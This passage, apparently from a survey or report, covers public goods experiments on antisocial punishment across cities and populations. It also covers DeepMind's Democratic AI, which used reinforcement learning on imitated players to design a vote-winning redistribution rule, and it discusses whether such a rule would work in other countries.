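So peer punishment can fail badly among people from countries where it usually succeeds, although different rules cannot explain the gap between Boston and Athens. The failures also differed in kind. Punishment raised average contributions among Alsobay and colleagues' players from 74 to 82 percent of the endowment in the second wave, and the losses came from the cost of punishing. In Athens and Muscat, contributions did not rise. No comparable experiment has varied the rules and the population together, and Alsobay and colleagues describe the interaction between them as largely unexplored. Abdullah Almaatouq, a co-author, warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals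 hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that these games are very different from real settings such as vaccination or recycling.

A smaller experiment in Spain shows that sanctions can work in a place where antisocial punishment is common. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, recruited 116 students in Valencia. Some played an ordinary public goods game in fixed groups of four, and each received 50 units of money per round. The others played a version in which the lowest contribution alone determined what everyone received from the fund. All of them played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it.

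The change removes the reward for free riding. Suppose three players give 50 and the fourth gives 30. In the ordinary game, the fourth player earns 110 instead of the 100 they would earn by also giving 50. When the lowest contribution counts, that player earns only 80 and the other three earn 60 each, so a low contributor in this game is more likely to be cautious than greedy.

In the ordinary game, antisocial punishment was common and sanctions did little good, as in Athens. When the lowest contribution determined the group's payoff, students punished less, hardly ever punished antisocially and did not retaliate, and their groups ended up much better off. Fatas and Mateu did not repeat the comparison in a city like Boston, so their experiment cannot show whether changing the rules would close the gap between cities. It does show that people from the same place may punish antisocially in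 one shared project and hardly ever in another.

Salahshour and colleagues varied the reliability of punishment in an experiment with 320 players from 41 countries. For some players, each unit spent on punishment always removed three from the target. For others, it removed a random amount between zero and six, with the same average. The random version raised spending on antisocial punishment from 0.42 to 0.93 units and cut average earnings per round from 10.1 to 5.6. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that unreliable punishment may help explain why antisocial punishment is more common where the rule of law is weak. If they are right, some apparent differences in values may be reactions to institutions that don't work properly.

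### Preferences, norms and expectations

People in a town might contribute little to shared projects and punish anyone who contributes a lot. They may do this because of a preference, meaning that they like the result for its own sake. Someone who enjoys being ahead of the neighbors and will give something up to stay there has such a preference, whether or not anyone else approves.

The townspeople may instead share a norm against giving conspicuously more than the rest, and approve of punishing people who do. Suleiman and Samid raise this possibility for the pools in which many students punished both high and low contributors, and call it a "mediocrity norm".

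The town could also end up here without anyone liking or approving of it. Each person does what seems best given what the others are likely to do, and so confirms what the others expected. Economists call such a self-sustaining pattern of expectations an equilibrium. Fatas and Mateu's second game has many equilibria. If all four players give 10 units, each earns 60. If they all gave 50, each would earn 100, and they may all believe that everyone should. But a player who moves to 50 alone earns only 20, so nobody moves. An observer who saw only the contributions might conclude that this group placed little value on cooperation.

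Expectations influence behavior in these games. Sylwester and colleagues describe a one-shot experiment in which Russian and Swiss participants accurately predicted the amount of antisocial punishment. In Russia, the option to punish reduced cooperation mainly because the most generous players gave less, presumably to avoid being punished. Weber and colleagues likewise traced most of the gap in cooperation between the four countries they studied to what students expected of each other.

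*Homo cooperans* (2026) reports the largest study to treat these causes separately, a two-player experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries. About two-thirds cooperated. Participants' choices depended on their own preferences, their views about what people ought to do, and how much cooperation they expected. The strength of each influence varied between countries. People around the world underestimated how willing others were to cooperate, and when the researchers corrected this mistake, cooperation rose.

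The sixteen-city experiment cannot separate the three in the same way. The civic norms index comes closest to measuring a norm, but it records opinions about tax evasion and fare dodging. Someone who condemns both could still approve of punishing a player who gives too much.

A norm that people endorse is a value in the ordinary sense, although people also obey norms they privately reject. Preferences can be values, such as a wish for fair shares, or impulses that a person may later regret. Expectations about other people are beliefs, which can be wrong. Researchers cannot distinguish these using only records of what people do. They also have to ask people what they approve of and expect, and then see whether people act differently once they know what others are willing to do. If they do, their earlier behavior was a poor guide to what they wanted.

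## How did an AI system design a sharing rule, and from whose choices?

A sharing rule can penalize free riders so that players don't have to, but somebody has to choose the rule. People disagree about which ways of dividing a fund are fair, especially when some players start with more than others. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had an AI system search for the rule that would win the most votes from the players. They called the method Democratic AI and the resulting rule the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM).

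### One rich player and three poorer ones

Four players play a public goods game for ten rounds, with a fund that grows by a factor of 1.6. One player, the "head", receives 10 coins at the start of every round. The other three, the "tail" players, each receive the same amount, either 2, 4, 6 or 8 coins, or 10 in a version where everyone is equal. The head player is chosen at random, and endowments stay the same throughout.

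Koster and colleagues compared HCRM with three simpler rules, which they named after positions in political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule pays all players equally, as in the standard game. The libertarian rule pays players in proportion to the coins they contributed, which rewards contributing but preserves the inequality players start with. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their endowment they contributed, on the principle that people are responsible for their choices but not for their starting point.

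In the formulas below, *c* is a player's contribution, *e* is that player's endowment, *C* is the group's total contribution and *P* is the sum of the four players' fractions *c*/*e*. In the example, the players have endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and contribute 5, 4, 4 and 4. The 17 contributed coins grow to a fund of 27.2.

| Rule | Payout to a player | Head player receives | Each tail player receives |
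|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 1.6 × *C* / 4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 × *c* | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.6 × *C* × (*c*/*e*) / *P* | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player's contribution counts as 0.5 and each tail player's as 1, for a total of 3.5. The head player therefore receives one seventh of the fund, despite contributing the most coins.

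A head player who notices this has good reason to stop contributing. The next table shows what happens under the liberal egalitarian rule if the tail players keep contributing everything.

| Head player contributes | Fund | Head player earns | Each tail player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.2 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 27.2 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 35.2 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The head player does best by keeping all 10 coins, and each tail player then loses up to 2.4 coins a round. The problem depends on each tail player's endowment, *t*. If everyone contributes everything, the rule splits the fund equally and pays each player 4 + 1.2*t* coins, which exceeds the 10 coins the head player could have kept only if *t* is above 5. With equal endowments the problem disappears, because the liberal egalitarian and libertarian formulas then give identical payouts.

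In an experiment with 756 people, players behaved roughly as expected from the arithmetic. Head players' contributions fell over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute, but head players' contributions stayed flat over the rounds and were lower when the others were poorer.

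### How the system found its rule

Training an AI system on live players would have been slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues first built virtual players, neural networks that imitate people. They trained the networks on 4,809 recorded games from pilot experiments, according to the preprint of their article, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). After each round, a virtual player receives the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players and assigns a probability to each contribution it could make next, from 0 coins up to its endowment. Training adjusted the network until these probabilities matched people's actual choices as closely as possible. The networks were small even for 2022, and training them took less than six hours on ordinary processors.

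The virtual players also needed a way to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much the fund had paid them relative to their endowment. Koster and colleagues turned this into a formula for the chance that a virtual player prefers rule A to rule B:

probability of voting for A = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)))

Here *R* is the total that the fund pays the player over ten rounds, divided by the player's endowment. If both rules pay the same, the chance is 50 percent. If rule A pays one endowment more in total, the chance rises to about 80 percent. That takes 4 extra coins for a tail player with an endowment of 4, but 10 extra coins for the head player.

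The formula leaves out the coins that players keep. Suppose a head player contributes nothing under one rule and earns 10 coins a round, then contributes 5 under another and earns 8.9. The fund pays this player nothing under the first rule and 3.9 coins a round under the second, so the formula gives a near-certain probability of a vote for the second rule, although the player earns less under it. The formula summarizes how people voted in the pilot games, and it could mislead in situations that were rare there.

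To choose an opponent for the AI system's rule in training, Koster and colleagues defined a family of rules with two adjustable settings. One sets how far a player's payout depends on their own contribution rather than on other people's, and the other sets how far the rule measures contributions as fractions of endowments rather than in coins. All three simple rules belong to this family. The researchers ran elections between rules in the family, with virtual players as voters. The liberal egalitarian rule beat every rival, so they used it as the opponent.

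The last component, the network that designs the rule, receives the four players' endowments and contributions in each round and outputs four shares that add up to the whole fund. It doesn't use information from earlier rounds, and the order in which players are listed doesn't affect their shares. At each of 10,000 training steps, the computer simulated 512 games under the network's current rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, then collected 2,048 simulated votes. It then adjusted the network to raise the expected number of votes for its rule. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

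Koster and colleagues then tried the trained rule on new people, added the results to their data and repeated the process before settling on the final version.

### What HCRM does

HCRM broadly follows the liberal egalitarian rule, since it pays players according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. The main difference is that a player who contributes less than about half of their endowment gets almost nothing back.

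Suppose one tail player in the earlier example gives only 1 of their 4 coins, while the others contribute as before. The liberal egalitarian rule would still pay that player about 2 coins. HCRM would pay them close to none, and the other three would get that money instead, because HCRM always pays out the whole fund. Unlike peer punishment, HCRM penalizes free riders without making the group poorer.

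HCRM also departs from the simple rules when everyone has the same endowment. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues explain in *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a later review of the field, that it then pays generous contributors more than their proportional share. They suggest this helped players, who did not know the rule in advance, discover sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

Because the network has no memory, Koster and colleagues could plot its whole policy as a surface, with the head player's contribution on one axis and the tail players' average contribution on the other. Players rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian rule. The researchers admit this is odd, since no rule could be simpler than an equal split.

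### How people voted

Each group in the main tests played 34 rounds. The first ten used an equal split, to teach players the game. Two "referees", known to players only as A and B, then divided the fund for ten rounds each. One was HCRM and the other a rival rule, in an order that varied between groups. Players received no explanation of either rule and had to learn from their payouts. They then voted for the referee they wanted in the four final rounds, which also earned them money. A referee's chance of selection equaled its share of the group's four votes, so each vote changed the odds and nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

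The table gives HCRM's share of the vote against each rival. The breakdown by endowment comes from vote counts in the preprint, and the totals in the last row come from the published article. Koster and colleagues trained the "rational" rule without virtual players that imitate people.

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against "rational" rule |
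|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 48.0% |
| All, as published | 66.2% | 60.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% |

HCRM clearly beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules at every level of inequality. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule is much less secure. The published 54.5 percent is 951 votes out of 1,744, but the counts in the preprint add up to 951 out of 1,768, or 53.8 percent. The larger total is probably correct because it fits the number of participants in the published article.

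More importantly, much of that lead comes from games in which everyone had the same endowment. In games with unequal endowments, where the problem is difficult, HCRM won 711 of 1,396 votes (50.9 percent) against the liberal egalitarian rule. The libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical when endowments are equal, yet HCRM won 59.8 percent of votes against one and 64.5 percent against the other in those games, which gives a rough idea of how much chance affects these figures.

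Under the greatest inequality, HCRM lost to the liberal egalitarian rule, with 43.5 percent of the votes. The published article's main text does not give this figure. It combines the two most unequal conditions, in which HCRM won 47.4 percent, and reports no reliable difference. Its test could detect only whether HCRM was more popular than its rival, not whether it was less popular. If all 372 votes in the most unequal condition had been independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large only one or two times in a hundred. But the four members of each group voted on the same two games, so the evidence is weaker than that.

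The virtual players' votes did not predict this defeat. In the most unequal condition, HCRM won 51.3 percent of their votes but 43.5 percent of real people's. With equal endowments, it won 51.9 percent of the virtual votes and 64.5 percent of the real ones. The virtual players were good enough to produce a popular rule, but their votes poorly predicted how close each election would be, even among the kind of people they imitated.

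### Did the human data matter?

Koster and colleagues trained a second network with simulated players who adjusted their contributions each round to increase their own immediate earnings. The resulting rule favored three of the four voters by paying mainly the tail players. But real head players, who received little, soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. HCRM won 57.2 percent of the 736 votes between the two rules.

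The two rules were about equally popular when endowments were equal, so imitating real people seems to have mattered mainly when players started with unequal endowments. The comparison also understates the role of human data, because the "rational" players decided their contributions without it but voted according to the formula that Koster and colleagues had derived from human data.

Other work that relied on simulated self-interest has produced rules that voters would be hard to persuade to accept. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, a system that set taxes for artificial agents who gathered materials and built houses in a simulated world. It chose marginal tax rates above 50 percent at every income level and as high as 80 percent for lower incomes.

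Koster and colleagues also compared HCRM with human referees. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. The test used endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, one of the hardest conditions for HCRM. HCRM won 62.4 percent of the votes according to the published article and 63.3 percent according to the preprint. The researchers delayed HCRM's decisions by about as long as people take, so that players wouldn't favor it for being faster.

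The human referees were more reluctant than HCRM to give the head player a low payout, and they did less to reward tail players who gave generously from small endowments. They had also practiced on only three full games and one shorter one, while HCRM had practiced on millions. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this difference but point out that the referees brought a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair treatment. HCRM beat briefly trained amateurs, but the result doesn't show that it would beat the best rule people could devise with time and expert help.

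### Whose choices shaped the rule

Particular people influenced HCRM at almost every stage, beginning with recruitment, although it contains no explicit assumption about nationality or culture. Over about eight months, Koster and colleagues advertised the game to people in the UK and the USA on two websites for paid online tasks, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. The three main experiments had 4,776 participants, and the pilot experiments supplied about 4,000 more sets of data. The researchers recorded no personal information, so they cannot tell whether British and American players voted differently, or whether age or income made a difference.

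The virtual players had these people's habits, so if the pilot players tended to withdraw after a low payout, the virtual players would too, and the network would learn to avoid rules that led to withdrawal. These habits can matter a lot, since the "rational" simulated players, who behaved differently, led to a very different rule. The recordings were also imperfect, because in 2,318 of the 4,809 training games, at least one player had dropped out and a program that responded at random had taken their place. The researchers did not train the virtual players to imitate the random responses, but the people who stayed in those games had been reacting to them.

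The voting formula also came from the pilot games. It uses the same slope for everyone and leaves out what other players receive. Koster and colleagues tried adding inequality and other players' payouts when they analyzed the votes in the main experiments, but this made the predictions worse. In a questionnaire after the vote, the strongest predictor of a person's choice was which referee they thought would make them better off. Judgments about fairness and the good of the group also predicted votes, so the players were mostly but not entirely self-interested. A formula fitted to people who cared more about equality, or about finishing ahead of their neighbors, would have given the network a different target.

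The researchers chose the rules that HCRM competed against. They drew three simple ones from debates in Western political philosophy, and the article cites Robert Nozick for the libertarian rule and Ronald Dworkin for the liberal egalitarian one. The virtual players then picked the strongest member of the family, so British and American habits also influenced which rule HCRM had to beat. No rule in the family can withhold payment below a threshold, so HCRM was never tested against a fixed, human-written rule that punishes free riders as it does.

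Koster and colleagues also had to choose how to combine the votes. They describe their method as majoritarian, and they trained the network to win as many votes as possible, with each vote counting equally. A rule that three players slightly prefer and one player hates therefore scores higher than a rule that wins two votes. They pooled all participants' votes, so the total could not show whether groups of voters disagreed. They also chose who would be in the minority, giving one player more than the other three because the well-off are outnumbered in most societies.

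The people who tested HCRM came from the same two countries as the people whose games had trained the virtual players. Its success shows that the method can produce a rule that new players from those countries will vote for, but the test doesn't show whether players elsewhere would.

### The limits that its designers stated

Koster and colleagues say their results do not support "AI government", in which AI systems make policy without human intervention. They present Democratic AI as a way to develop policy proposals, with elected representatives still deciding which to adopt. In the preprint, they add that people should judge whether any new mechanism is safe, workable and fair, and that researchers keep some control by choosing the rival mechanisms.

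Koster and colleagues also warn that the method could favor a majority at the expense of a minority. They consider this less serious in their own game, where the minority is the richest player, but accept that it could be a danger elsewhere. They suggest one remedy, which is to change what the network maximizes so that it also protects minorities, much as constitutions and laws do. On DeepMind's website, they say that more work is needed on how to weigh the preferences of majorities and minorities.

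The findings are also limited because players did not know that an AI system had designed one of the referees, and they might have preferred a human referee had they known. Players also learned each rule by playing under it for ten rounds. Voters learn about most real policies from descriptions, and people sometimes choose differently when they read a description.

Three years later, the review by Tacchetti and colleagues still described research of this kind as largely proof of concept. Seven of its nine authors were DeepMind employees who owned stock in its parent company, so they had little obvious reason to play down the results. Tacchetti and colleagues write that AI-designed mechanisms are not ready for real-world use, especially for sensitive matters such as redistributing wealth. They also concede that training on votes captures only a limited form of democracy, without deliberation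 or representative leadership, which is relevant to whether the method's name is accurate.

The review also identifies a circular problem. Designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but people behave differently under different rules, so the best data for the model would come from people playing under a rule that does not yet exist. A model that imitates people also cannot predict a sudden change in what everyone expects of everyone else, such as the jump in demand for telephones once enough people owned one. Participants who know that their play will train a future rule might play strategically to influence it.

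### What followed

The same group had already tried to solve the circular problem. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) began with a rule that divided the fund at random. Each group played two games under the same rule and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed only in how people played, so the votes showed which outcomes players liked. The researchers trained new virtual players on this data, improved the rule by having it compete for votes against a copy of itself, and tested the improved version on new people. After seven cycles, further training made little difference.

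This method needs no rival chosen in advance. It also replaces the fixed voting formula with one learned from all four players' endowments, contributions and payouts, which could in principle capture voters' concern for others. It used 1,656 participants and about a quarter as many games as HCRM's training. The final rule won 54.3 percent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It resembled HCRM, including the threshold, which suggests that the threshold was not an accident of how the researchers had trained HCRM.

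*HCMD-zero* also gives direct evidence that people adapt to the rule they live under. Virtual players trained in the early cycles became steadily worse at predicting what people did in later ones. Balaguer and colleagues also point out that their method requires people to live under unfinished rules. This is harmless in a game for small sums but could do damage if the rule set someone's taxes.

The next project changed the goal from votes to earnings. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied a common pool of 200 units that four players could exhaust. In each round, a manager gave players units from the pool, and each player decided how many to return. Returned units grew by 40 percent, up to the pool's limit. When the manager shared the units equally, players kept too much and the pool usually ran out. When players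 received units in proportion to what they had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under this rule, no group still had all four players active after 40 rounds.

Groups under an AI manager trained to maximize their total earnings earned about 150 percent more than groups under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal. The manager cut off players who returned little, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to draw them back. It was also stricter when the pool was low. Unlike HCRM, it had a memory, which made its behavior harder to explain.

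The researchers therefore wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule is close to proportional until the pool is almost full, then moves towards equal shares. If the pool holds *R* units, the manager divides a fraction (*R*/200)<sup>22</sup> of it equally, about 32 percent at 190 units and 10 percent at 180. In the last direct comparison, a retrained AI manager produced higher earnings, but the simple rule produced more equality and players clearly preferred it. They may have liked it partly because they understood it. The instructions explained how the simple rule worked, but said only that the AI manager aimed to make players as much money as possible. Even so, people would not necessarily choose the rule that maximizes earnings.

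All the participants in these experiments came from the UK and the USA. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues say they do not know whether the results hold for anyone else. They also collected no demographic data, so they cannot compare groups within the two countries.

*An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) later applied the idea to auctions, using language models to write rules for returning surplus payments to bidders. After 65 rounds of revision, the system arrived at a rule that economists and computer scientists had already published. Written rules like these are easier to inspect than a neural network.

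*Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on sharing rules without an AI designer. In it, 76 groups of five either shared the fund equally or voted each round on whether to divide it among the higher contributors, the lower contributors or everyone. When voting was free, contributions averaged 6.99 coins out of 10, compared with 3.88 under equal sharing without a vote. Most players used their votes to reward higher contributors. When a vote cost 3 coins, 40 percent of votes went unused and contributions averaged 5.12. The researchers did not impose a rule that rewarded contributors on any group, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of voting from the benefit of the rule that voters chose. But it shows that players can create effective incentives for themselves, at least when voting is free.

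*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the common-pool problem to large networks in which each player shares several pools with different neighbors. Equal sharing reduced cooperation almost to zero, and proportional sharing kept it at about half. A trained planner raised it to nearly 100 percent and produced much less inequality than proportional sharing did. All the players were simulated and changed their behavior according to a standard formula based on payoffs, so whether the planner would work with real people depends on how well that formula describes them.

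## Would the rule work in another population?

Everyone who took part in training or testing HCRM played from the UK or the USA. *Deep mechanism design*, the 2025 review that HCRM's designers helped write, describes no test of the rule in any other country. Any claim about how the rule would perform in Athens or Muscat is therefore an inference from other experiments.

The UK and the USA are also unusual places to recruit players. Among the sixteen student pools that Herrmann and colleagues compared, Boston had the least antisocial punishment and Nottingham the third least. HCRM's players were people who do paid tasks online, so they may have differed from students in either city. But if they were at all similar, Koster and colleagues built the rule from the play of people who rarely punish generous players.

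### Why HCRM might travel well

Antisocial punishment requires players to be able to punish each other, which HCRM doesn't allow. A free rider in Athens who resented a generous player would have no way to take that player's coins, and one who got nothing from the fund would have no punisher to take revenge on. Herrmann and colleagues draw a similar lesson at the end of their article, where they suggest that the harm from antisocial punishment is another reason for modern societies to shun revenge and leave punishment to the state.

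With equal shares and peer punishment, a player who wants to finish ahead can keep their own tokens or pay to destroy other people's. HCRM instead ties payouts to contributions, which Koster and colleagues note gives players a strong incentive to compete to contribute more. The rivalry that probably drives some of the antisocial punishment in Muscat could therefore raise contributions there.

Cities where peer punishment fails, such as Athens, also have more to gain from a new rule. In Boston, peer punishment already brought contributions close to the maximum, so a new rule could add little.

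Some evidence suggests that a rule can work on players very unlike the ones it came from. *Deep mechanism design* describes a sharing rule that researchers trained entirely on simulated players. The rule encouraged those players to contribute, and it did the same with groups of real people playing for money. Simulated players seem to differ from real people more than Britons differ from Greeks. But that result is about contributions, and people may vote against a rule that makes them contribute.

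The argument is weaker outside the laboratory. HCRM's players were anonymous and could do nothing to each other between rounds. In a village with a shared well, somebody who loses their share under the rule may know which neighbors gave the most, and can still insult them or damage their property. In the experiments, a computer applied HCRM to everybody in the same way, but a real community would need somebody to run it. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak, so the places with the most to gain from taking punishment away from individuals may be the places where people have the least reason to trust whoever takes it over.

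### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its rule is simpler than HCRM. Four players each start a round with 10 coins and can contribute to a shared fund, which is then multiplied by 1.6. The rule divides the fund among the players who gave at least 5 coins, in proportion to their contributions, and gives the others nothing. If nobody gives at least 5, all four get equal shares.

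In the first group, all four players give 7 coins. In the second, three players give 3 coins and one gives 7.

| Player | Coins after one round, threshold rule | Coins after one round, equal sharing |
|---|---|---|
| First group, each player | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Second group, each player who gives 3 | 7.0 | 13.4 |
| Second group, the player who gives 7 | 28.6 | 9.4 |

The first group has no reason to prefer one rule over another. In the second, three players lose almost half their earnings under the threshold rule, and if nothing changed, the group would vote it out three to one.

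But they have good reason to change. If one of them gave 5 coins while the others carried on as before, that player would end the round with 17 coins instead of 7. A player who cares only about coins does best under this rule by giving all 10, whatever the others do, and if everyone does so, each ends with 16. Players therefore need less trust in each other than under equal sharing.

So the vote depends on how quickly the low contributors learn. The next table shows what happens if they give 3 coins for the first few of ten rounds and 7 after that. Under equal sharing they would give 3 throughout, and the fourth player gives 7 under either rule. The last column uses the voting formula that Koster and colleagues derived from British and American players, which counts what the fund pays a player but not the coins the player keeps.

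| Rounds before the low contributors change | Each one's total earnings | Total paid by the fund | Chance of a vote for the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 142.0 | 112.0 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 134.8 | 100.8 | 99% |
| 2 | 127.6 | 89.6 | 97% |
| 4 | 113.2 | 67.2 | 61% |
| 5 | 106.0 | 56.0 | 25% |
| Never change | 70.0 | 0.0 | under 0.1% |
| Equal sharing, for comparison | 134.0 | 64.0 | – |

The rule survives under the formula if the low contributors change within four rounds, but their actual earnings leave them better off only if they change right after the first round. Voters in another country who paid more attention to the coins they had kept might therefore reject a rule that British and American voters would accept.

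The comparison is biased against the threshold rule because contributions under equal sharing usually fall. If all four players had given 3 coins throughout, each would have earned 118, and the low contributors could have taken three rounds to change and still earned more.

### What could differ from place to place

Starting contributions, which look decisive in the example, don't follow the pattern one might expect. When they could not punish, students in Muscat and Minsk contributed about half their endowment on average, roughly HCRM's threshold, while students in Nottingham contributed about a third. Only five of the sixteen pools averaged half or more. If low contributions were enough to make the rule fail, it should have had trouble in Britain.

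In the first round with punishment, the pools that later punished more antisocially contributed less (a rank correlation of −0.78). But if their students contributed less because they expected to be punished, they would not have that worry under HCRM.

People may also react differently to a sanction. In all but one of the 16 participant pools, below-average contributors who lost tokens gave more in the next round, but the increase was statistically significant in only 11. The increase was smallest where antisocial punishment was most common. If people in those places ignore a sanction, they could keep giving 3 coins and collecting nothing.

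Whether this would happen under HCRM depends on why the students reacted so little. If they saw no point in giving more because others would punish them anyway, HCRM removes the problem, since a player who gives more gets more. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that students in some cities may have felt less ashamed when punished. HCRM would not change that, but shame matters less when contributing earns a player more. On either explanation, reactions to HCRM should vary less than reactions to peer punishment did.

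A third possibility is that people resent the sanction itself. After each round, Koster and colleagues showed players what the referee had paid everyone next to what an equal split would have paid, so a low contributor could see how much the referee had taken away and who had received it. Some people would learn from this to contribute more, while others might contribute even less out of spite. The sixteen-city data cannot show which reaction to expect, because those students never faced a referee.

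People in another population might vote differently even if they contributed the same amounts. Koster and colleagues tried to predict the votes from payouts and contributions, but these did not fully explain HCRM's advantage over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. Something else mattered to these voters, and it may matter more or less elsewhere. In the worked example, the one generous player in the second group receives the whole fund and ends with four times as much as anyone else. People who share a norm against standing out may see that as a reward for bad behavior.

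A rule can also fail because its designers misjudged the players. The rule trained on self-interested simulated players lost to HCRM for this reason. But those simulated players were an extreme case, and probably differed from the British more than Greeks or Omanis do. When endowments were equal, as in the worked example, the rule trained on simulated players was also about as popular as HCRM.

It is also mildly reassuring that training produced much the same rule over a wide range of assumptions about how strongly payouts influence votes, so HCRM doesn't depend on the exact figure in the British and American formula. Those assumptions don't cover people who vote on some other basis, such as how far ahead of the others they finish. Koster and colleagues also tested their virtual players against 384 new people, including some with endowments that did not appear in the training data. Those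 people again came from the UK and the USA, and *Deep mechanism design* warns that models of this kind can predict badly in situations unlike the ones they learned from.

HCRM would probably raise contributions in most populations if everyone started with the same endowment, because each player would profit from giving more. It is much less certain that people would vote for it. With unequal endowments, there is little basis for a prediction, because HCRM barely matched the liberal egalitarian rule even in its original population.

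### Would people choose to spare the generous?

A population could write its own rule instead of importing one. In *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, Ertan, Page and Putterman (2005) had 160 students at Brown University in the United States play 30 rounds of a public goods game in fixed groups of four. Each group held separate votes on whether to allow punishing members who gave less than, exactly, or more than the group's average. Half of the groups first tried three rounds without punishment and three with unrestricted punishment, then voted three times. The other half voted five times, starting before the first round.

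None of the 160 group votes allowed members to punish above-average contributors. Groups voted 98 times to allow punishment of below-average contributors only and 56 times to ban punishment altogether. In the other six votes, they allowed punishment of average contributors, and in four of those, of below-average contributors too. *Who to punish?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2009), the published version, describes a distinct reluctance to allow any punishment at first. Before each new vote, the students saw which rules the other groups in their session had chosen and how much those groups had earned. By the final vote, nearly all groups allowed punishment of low contributors.

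When punishment was unrestricted, these students directed 28 percent of their punishments at above-average contributors. No group voted to allow such punishment, which suggests that people can punish generous contributors fairly often without wanting a rule that permits it.

Allowing punishment of low contributors only appears to have raised contributions. Of the 17 groups that tried unrestricted punishment and later switched to this rule, 14 contributed more in their first three rounds under it than they had before. Free riding also became less profitable. The lower contributor in a pair earned more than the higher one 72 percent of the time under unrestricted punishment, but only 35 percent of the time in the first three rounds after a group restricted it. Some of the improvement may have come from experience, since the restricted rounds always came later.

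American students thus adopted a rule with HCRM's main feature, that low contributors lose and generous ones do not. Majority voting helped produce this outcome. Individual students voted to allow punishment of high contributors in 111 of 640 cases, or 17 percent, and low contributors were more likely to vote this way. At that rate, a group of four rarely has a majority in favor. If half of all students had wanted to allow this punishment and voted independently, about three groups in ten would have had a majority in favor.

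Nobody knows how common that wish is in the places where people punish the generous most. In *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished*, Gächter and Herrmann (2011) ran public goods games with 566 younger and older people in urban and rural Russia. The option to punish did not raise cooperation, and people in all four groups punished contributors. They conclude that punishment can undermine a group's ability to govern itself. But they compared games with and without punishment, and did not ask participants which punishments they would permit. If Russians voted as the students at Brown did, they might ban punishing contributors at the first opportunity, and self-government would look more promising than the experiment suggests.

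### Does it matter who chooses the rule?

Koster and colleagues measured players' contributions under referees the players had not chosen. If people cooperate more under rules they choose themselves, those results may not accurately predict how HCRM would perform in a population that had voted to adopt it.

There is some evidence from outside the laboratory that people follow rules more when they have a say in them. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, cite research finding that farmers broke irrigation rules less often when they had written the rules themselves, and that Swiss cantons with more democratic participation had less tax evasion. But farmers who manage to agree on rules may be more cooperative to begin with. A fair comparison needs people who wanted the same rule, some of whom chose it and some of whom had it imposed on them.

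Dal Bó and colleagues set up that comparison with 276 students at Brown. Students played in pairs, each choosing to cooperate or defect. Each earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. After ten rounds, groups of four voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the defector's 60 points to 48. A computer then randomly either followed the vote or overrode it with a random choice, and the students were shown which had happened. The researchers knew how every student had voted, including those whose votes were overridden.

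The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round after the vote, in groups that had the fine.

| Student's own vote | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

Part of the gap in the last row exists because groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters. After adjusting for this, Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when students chose it and by 36 when the computer imposed it. They warn that this is a problem for policy trials in general, because a policy may work differently when people choose it than when researchers assign it to them.

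The advantage came from the fine's supporters. Students who had voted against it cooperated no more in that first round when their group had chosen it, although only 17 students were in that position. They cooperated more in some later rounds, partly because they had met supporters who were cooperating.

Choosing the fine may have helped because the fine worked only if students trusted each other. Even with the fine, cooperating paid better than defecting only if the partner was at least 94 percent likely to cooperate. Students in a group that had just voted for the fine might find it easier to trust their partners that much.

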